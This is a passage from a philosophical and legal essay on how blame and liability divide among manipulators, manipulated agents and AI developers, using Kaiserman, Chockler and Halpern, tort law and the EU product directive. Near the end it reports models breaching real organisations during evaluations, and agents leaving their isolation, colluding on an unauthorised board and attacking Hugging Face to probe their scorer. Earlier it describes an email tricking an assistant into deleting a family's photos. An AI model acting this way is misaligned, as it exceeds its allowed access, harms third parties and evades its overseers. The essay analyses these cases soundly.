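When we say that Dana could easily have withheld the file, we imagine the same person, Dana, deciding in each possible situation. A hundred runs of the assistant share the same parameters, but no run has any memory of the others. We could regard them as one agent that resists nagging 45% of the time, or as a hundred short-lived agents, 45 of which withheld the file.

If the runs are separate agents, the ratio describes a group and may be weak evidence of how hard it was for any one of them to refuse. Similarly, the behaviour of a hundred clerks who took the same training course as Dana may be weak evidence of how hard it was for Dana to keep the file. The apparent gap between recognising a wrong and acting on that recognition also becomes harder to interpret, because in Li and colleagues' experiment one run committed the violation and another condemned it.

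A model is easier to see as a single agent over time if it has memory. Ling and colleagues' models carried information from each period to the next, so when GPT-5.4 broke the investment limit in period 11, it had a record of complying ten times. If the law firm's assistant kept a similar record of the man's earlier emails and its own refusals, we could at least ask whether refusing him had become harder for it.

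## How blame is divided among manipulator, developer and manipulated agent

When the caller's scheme is discovered, Dana's friends may say that the real blame belongs to him. They seem to assume that the more blame he deserves, the less she does. A common exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy relies on the same assumption. A person who feels guilty about an event divides a pie chart among everyone responsible for it, and finds that her own slice is smaller than she thought.

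### Whether blame has a fixed total

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman rejected this assumption in 1985. He held that a person's responsibility for an outcome never falls merely because other people are responsible for it too. Kaiserman agrees, and imagines two assassins who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. If responsibility had a fixed total, each assassin would be only half as responsible as a lone gunman, so a murderer could halve his responsibility by acting with an accomplice.

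Zimmerman and Kaiserman disagree about a case in which two assassins shoot a man and it takes both bullets to kill him. Kaiserman thinks each assassin is then less responsible for the death, because his shot only contributed to causing it. Zimmerman answers that any shot kills only if other conditions hold, such as the victim's not wearing a bulletproof vest, and he sees no reason to treat a second gunman's shot differently from those conditions. Kaiserman replies that when we ask who is responsible, we treat the missing vest as background and the second shot as a cause.

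But even on Kaiserman's view, the second gunman's guilt doesn't affect how responsible the first assassin is. If the second gun had been lying on a shelf and had gone off by itself, the first assassin would be just as responsible, and nobody would be responsible for the second shot.

Dana's implanted urge works the same way. Her responsibility depends on how she came to act, whoever or whatever caused the urge. Her own reasons contributed 0.6 and the urge contributed 0.4, but she and the caller aren't dividing a single quantity of responsibility because these add up to 1. If a storm had caused the urge, Dana would still be responsible to degree 0.6, and nobody would be responsible for the other 0.4. A stronger urge would increase the caller's contribution and reduce hers, which would lower her responsibility, but an equally strong urge caused by a storm would lower it just as much.

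With threats, the total can exceed 1. In another of Kaiserman's cases, a woman who wants a man dead sends a trolley towards ten people, knowing that a bystander will divert it and so kill the man. Many philosophers say that the bystander's responsibility shifts to her. Kaiserman points out that the bystander has the same reason to divert the trolley, and responds to it in the same way, as if the trolley had run away by accident. So he is responsible for the death, though he may deserve praise for saving ten people, and the woman can be fully responsible as well. Similarly, the caller's wickedness does not strengthen the excuse that the threat gives Dana.

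We can also ask whether Dana's decision reduces the caller's responsibility. Suppose a man plants a bomb and lights the fuse. The fuse fizzles out, but a passer-by with his own grudge against the victim relights it. The bomber seems less responsible than if the fuse had burned through. But he would also seem less responsible if lightning had relit it, so the passer-by's guilt can't explain this. Kaiserman's explanation is that planting the bomb was not enough to cause the death.

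For Kaiserman, whether the first person's act was enough depends on whether the second person responded in a normal or proper way. If a passenger jumps from a recklessly driven car in fear of his life and breaks a leg, we tend to hold the driver fully responsible. This test works well for a threat that leaves someone no reasonable alternative, but less well for the impostor. Dana's failure to ring back was improper, yet it hardly seems to reduce the impostor's responsibility, since he was relying on it. Kaiserman could say that skipping such checks is common enough to count as normal, but then an impostor who deliberately picked an unusually careless clerk would be less responsible than one who fooled a typical clerk, which is hard to accept.

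English criminal law doesn't divide a fixed amount of guilt between the two either. Under an 1861 Act, someone who procures a serious offence can be punished "as a principal offender", and the person who commits it can still be guilty. *Against Accomplice Liability* (Kaiserman, 2021) argues for abandoning this kind of liability, so one can reject a fixed total without accepting the present law.

### Chockler and Halpern's measure

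The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure responsibility by how close an act came to being decisive:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. If the act wasn't a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is 0.

Suppose Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0. No single vote was decisive, because Mr B would still have won 10–1 if one voter had switched sides. But if five voters had switched, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining vote for Mr B would have been decisive. Chockler (2016) explains in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that k, the number of other votes that must change to make a given vote decisive, is therefore 5. Each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 1/6. If Mr B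 had won 6–5, each of his six voters would already have been decisive, so k would be 0 and each would have a degree of responsibility of 1.

| Result | k | Each winning voter | Total for the winning voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6, or about 1.83 |
| 1001–0 | 500 | 1/501 | 1001/501, or about 2 |

The totals differ, and none equals 1. Halpern writes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that degree of responsibility "does not act like probability at all".

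If Dana's grudge and the implanted urge were both needed to make her send the file, each has degree 1 on this measure, no matter how weak the grudge or how strong the urge. If either would have been enough on its own, each has degree 1/2. By contrast, Kaiserman reduces each assassin's responsibility only when both bullets were needed to kill the victim.

Kaiserman seems closer to the truth about blame than Chockler and Halpern, at least when two assassins shoot and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. Chockler and Halpern's measure halves an assassin's responsibility because someone else was also shooting, which is what Zimmerman objected to. Kaiserman suspects that they were influenced by the idea of a fixed total of responsibility. They say that responsibility for a unanimous vote is more "diffuse", but admit that it also seems more diffuse when a motion passes 100–99 than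 when it passes 1–0. Their measure gives every winning voter degree 1 in both of those votes, so the intuition apparently depends on how many people share the responsibility.

The measure also depends on how we describe a back-up. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If we describe only the throws and the broken bottle, each throw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If we add which rock hit the bottle, we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's didn't, and Suzy's degree rises to 1. But Billy never misses, and if we therefore exclude the scenario in which he throws alone and misses, her degree falls back to 1/2. The same choice arises for Frankfurt's Jones, who acts for his own reasons while Black waits to intervene, yet Jones's responsibility shouldn't depend on which scenarios we allow.

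These problems matter less in engineering, which is one of the uses Chockler and Halpern have in mind. If three states of a computer system each satisfy some requirement, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, and the system can survive the failure of any two of them. A low degree is desirable here because it means no single part is critical.

### Blame and what the agent knew

Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, separate from the degree of responsibility, that depends on what the agent believed before acting. It is the average of her degrees of responsibility in all the situations she thought possible, weighted by how probable she thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But if each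 thinks he is as likely as anyone to have the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the deceived Dana thought there was a 5% chance that the caller was an impostor. If he was an impostor, whether the file reached someone with no right to it depended entirely on her, so her degree of responsibility for that outcome would be 1. If he wasn't, there was no such outcome. Her degree of blame is therefore 0.05 × 1, or 0.05.

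Chockler and Halpern note that we may instead need to ask what an agent should have known. A doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug, unaware of its side effects, is not to blame given what he believed, but may be very much to blame given what he would have known if he had checked the patient's blood pressure. If Dana had rung back, she would have known that the caller was lying, and her degree of blame for sending the file anyway would have been 1. The impostor knew all along that he had no right to the file, so his degree of blame is 1 on either calculation, even if Dana's rises from 0.05 to 1.

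The formula does not yet measure how much blame anyone deserves, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them. It gives the same result whether Dana forgot to ring back or skipped the call because she hoped the client was in trouble.

### Partial liability in tort

Compensation does have a fixed total, because victims should not recover more than they lost. Tort law requires people to compensate those they have wrongfully harmed. In most cases, a defendant is liable for either all of a loss or none of it. In *Partial Liability*, Kaiserman (2017) argues instead that defendants should be liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss.

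An earlier version of the argument, in Kaiserman's thesis, compares two cases in which Big Corp and Little Corp negligently fail to replace old equipment, which short-circuits. In the first case, each starts a small fire that would have fizzled out alone, but the fires join and burn down Greta's house. If Big Corp contributed 0.4 and Little Corp 0.6, they owe Greta 40% and 60% of her losses. In the second case, each starts a fire large enough to cause the damage by itself. Both companies are then fully liable, and Greta can recover everything from either. Once one has paid, the other owes her nothing, because she has no loss left to repair. So even in tort, the companies' degrees of liability can add up to more than 1, although Greta can't recover more than she lost.

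Under the traditional rule of joint and several liability, Greta could recover all her losses from either company in both cases, and the company that paid could usually claim a contribution from the other. Defendants complain that this rule burdens whoever has the most money, even if they contributed very little to the loss. Australia introduced proportionate liability for some claims in the early 2000s, partly in response to these complaints. Since 1945, English courts have been able to reduce a claimant's damages if the claimant was partly at fault.

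An obvious objection to partial liability is that Greta has to bear 60% of her losses if Little Corp is insolvent. Kaiserman agrees that this is unjust, but attributes the injustice to how society distributes the costs of misfortune and doesn't think Big Corp has wronged her to that extent. On this view, the state or her community should help her with the missing 60%, just as they should if lightning had burned down her house. Critics also object that Little Corp may pay nothing in the case of the two large fires. Kaiserman answers that punishing it should be left to criminal law.

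Manipulation makes the objection about insolvency harder to answer, because an impostor hides on purpose, whereas Little Corp is insolvent by bad luck. Suppose the leak costs the client £10,000 and Dana's carelessness contributed 0.3. On Kaiserman's rule, the client could recover £3,000 from Dana, or more probably from the firm, but the impostor, who owes the other £7,000, has disappeared. Yet the firm required clerks to ring back to stop impostors. It seems strange that the firm should owe less because the thing it was supposed to guard against happened.

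### Defective products and third parties

The European Union has adopted a rule for defective products that avoids this result. Directive 2024/2853 covers products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the victim isn't reduced when a third party's act helped cause the damage, though the manufacturer may be able to recover money from the third party under national law. A court can reduce the manufacturer's liability if the victim's own fault contributed.

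Suppose a family buys an AI assistant to organise their photographs, and a stranger's email tricks it into deleting them all. If a court finds that the assistant was defective because people were entitled to expect it to withstand such a trick, the manufacturer has to compensate the family in full for their financial loss, even though the stranger planned the deletion. But the family first has to prove the defect, and showing that the assistant was deceived is not enough.

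The manufacturer can be liable without having been careless, so paying doesn't imply that it deserves blame. Article 13 doesn't reduce the stranger's blame either. It puts the risk that he can't be found on the company that made the product and can spread the cost among its customers.

The directive would probably not help the law firm's client. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), property damage and the loss of data they don't use professionally, but not for a loss of privacy alone. If the office assistant leaked the client's file and the leak only embarrassed the client, he would have to sue on some other ground.

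### What a developer can shift onto a user

Developers also try to influence how their models treat people who may be lying. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and judgement the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic traces most foreseeable failures of AI models to a few causes, including harmful values and limited knowledge of the context in which people are using the model. An assistant that believes a man posing as an investigator may fail for the second reason, because it doesn't know the facts he lied about.

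Suppose a developer tells its model that when a user gives false context to get help, responsibility for any harm shifts at least partly to that user. The user surely does become responsible, but it doesn't follow that the developer becomes less responsible. The lie may give the model something like Dana's excuse of ignorance, assuming a model can deserve blame at all. But the developer knows that some users will lie, and it decides how readily to train the model to believe them.

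If a developer uses such a statement in training, the model might also learn to check less carefully whenever a user offers a plausible story, since any harm would be the user's fault. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by training two otherwise identical models, one with the statement and one without, and lying to both.

Critics writing in Lawfare object that Anthropic's constitution gives Anthropic ultimate authority in a hierarchy of "principals", the parties on whose behalf Claude acts. They say that it leaves the implications for other developers and for users "thinly specified", and that this affects how people allocate responsibility. If Anthropic has the final say over how Claude should behave, that is a good reason to expect it to explain what Claude does, but a weaker reason to make it pay compensation. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes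 the constitution as a practical tool for alignment and not a source of legal liability, so a client seeking compensation would need to find a legal duty elsewhere.

### Having to answer without being at fault

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that someone who puts an AI agent to work may have to answer for what it does even if she did nothing wrong. They imagine the head of a research group whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approved every reply, she would gain little from the secretary, but if she only reviewed general patterns afterwards, she would miss too much. They recommend that she set out in advance the rules and values the secretary should follow and when it should refer a message to her, then inspect what it did and revise the rules.

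Baum and colleagues think that because she had this earlier opportunity to take precautions, she owes an answer to the people the secretary affects, whether or not she was at fault. They call this strict moral answerability. It is a demand for reasons, which she can meet by explaining what she allowed the secretary to do and why.

At the law firm, a partner may have written a sensible rule that the office assistant then broke. It would be unfair for the client to resent her as though she had sent the file herself, but he can reasonably ask her why the assistant had access to his file and what she will change. If she never looked at the records of what the assistant was doing, he may also have grounds to blame her. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures to specify the rules properly from failures to comply with them or to inspect the results, since different people may be responsible for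 each.

One worry is that blame may depend on luck. If two partners write the same rule and only one meets a fraudster clever enough to get round it, it would be hard to justify blaming her more than the other. Asking only her for an explanation seems much less unfair, because a client needs one and the request doesn't condemn her.

Answerability is also useful when many people contributed to a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface and poor investigation of earlier accidents. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed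 the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person.

Blame has no fixed total, so one person's share doesn't shrink just because others were involved. How much each person deserves depends on what they knew and could have done. Several may deserve a great deal, or none may deserve much. Andreas Matthias argues that the second outcome becomes more likely as people have less direct control over what computers do, and he calls the result a responsibility gap. Requiring someone to explain what happened, or a company to compensate the victims, would help the victims but wouldn't fill that gap, because neither shows that anyone deserves blame.

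### Two incidents in 2026

Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that three of its models had breached three real organisations during incorrectly set up cybersecurity evaluations, with the earliest dating back to April. If the models took the organisations to be practice targets, their position was similar to the deceived Dana's, except that nobody meant to deceive them. The faulty set-up would have given them both the false belief and the opportunity to act on it. There is then no manipulator to blame, but that does not by itself make the models more blameworthy. If a model saw signs that a target was real and carried on, it would have a weaker excuse, just as Dana would if she had suspected the caller and chosen not to check.

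The second case involved far more agents. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in another cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which tests AI agents, published a brief independent investigation in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was apparently to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

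If METR is right, these agents knew that something was scoring them, so they can't claim they didn't know they were in a test. They may still have been wrong about what the test allowed. No outsider seems to have manipulated them. OpenAI was responsible for its own evaluation, in which the scoring gave the agents something to investigate and the failed isolation let them investigate it together.

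The number of agents shouldn't reduce OpenAI's responsibility. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, if any one of the 700 agents could have carried out the attack alone, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/700. If the attack needed all of them, each has degree 1. But if the attack wouldn't have happened without the evaluation, OpenAI's decision to run the evaluation has degree 1 in both cases. How much blame OpenAI deserves depends on what its staff could have foreseen and what precautions they took, which the degree of responsibility doesn't measure.

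Both companies have partly answered for the incidents. Anthropic disclosed the breaches itself, reported in August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations, and disclosed a fourth incident in September. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and, as Axios reported, paused some of its training for two weeks. A company that publishes an account of an incident accepts that it has to explain it, but isn't thereby admitting fault or agreeing to pay. Hugging Face could not have relied on Article 13 for compensation even if the attack had come after December, because the directive compensates only individuals.
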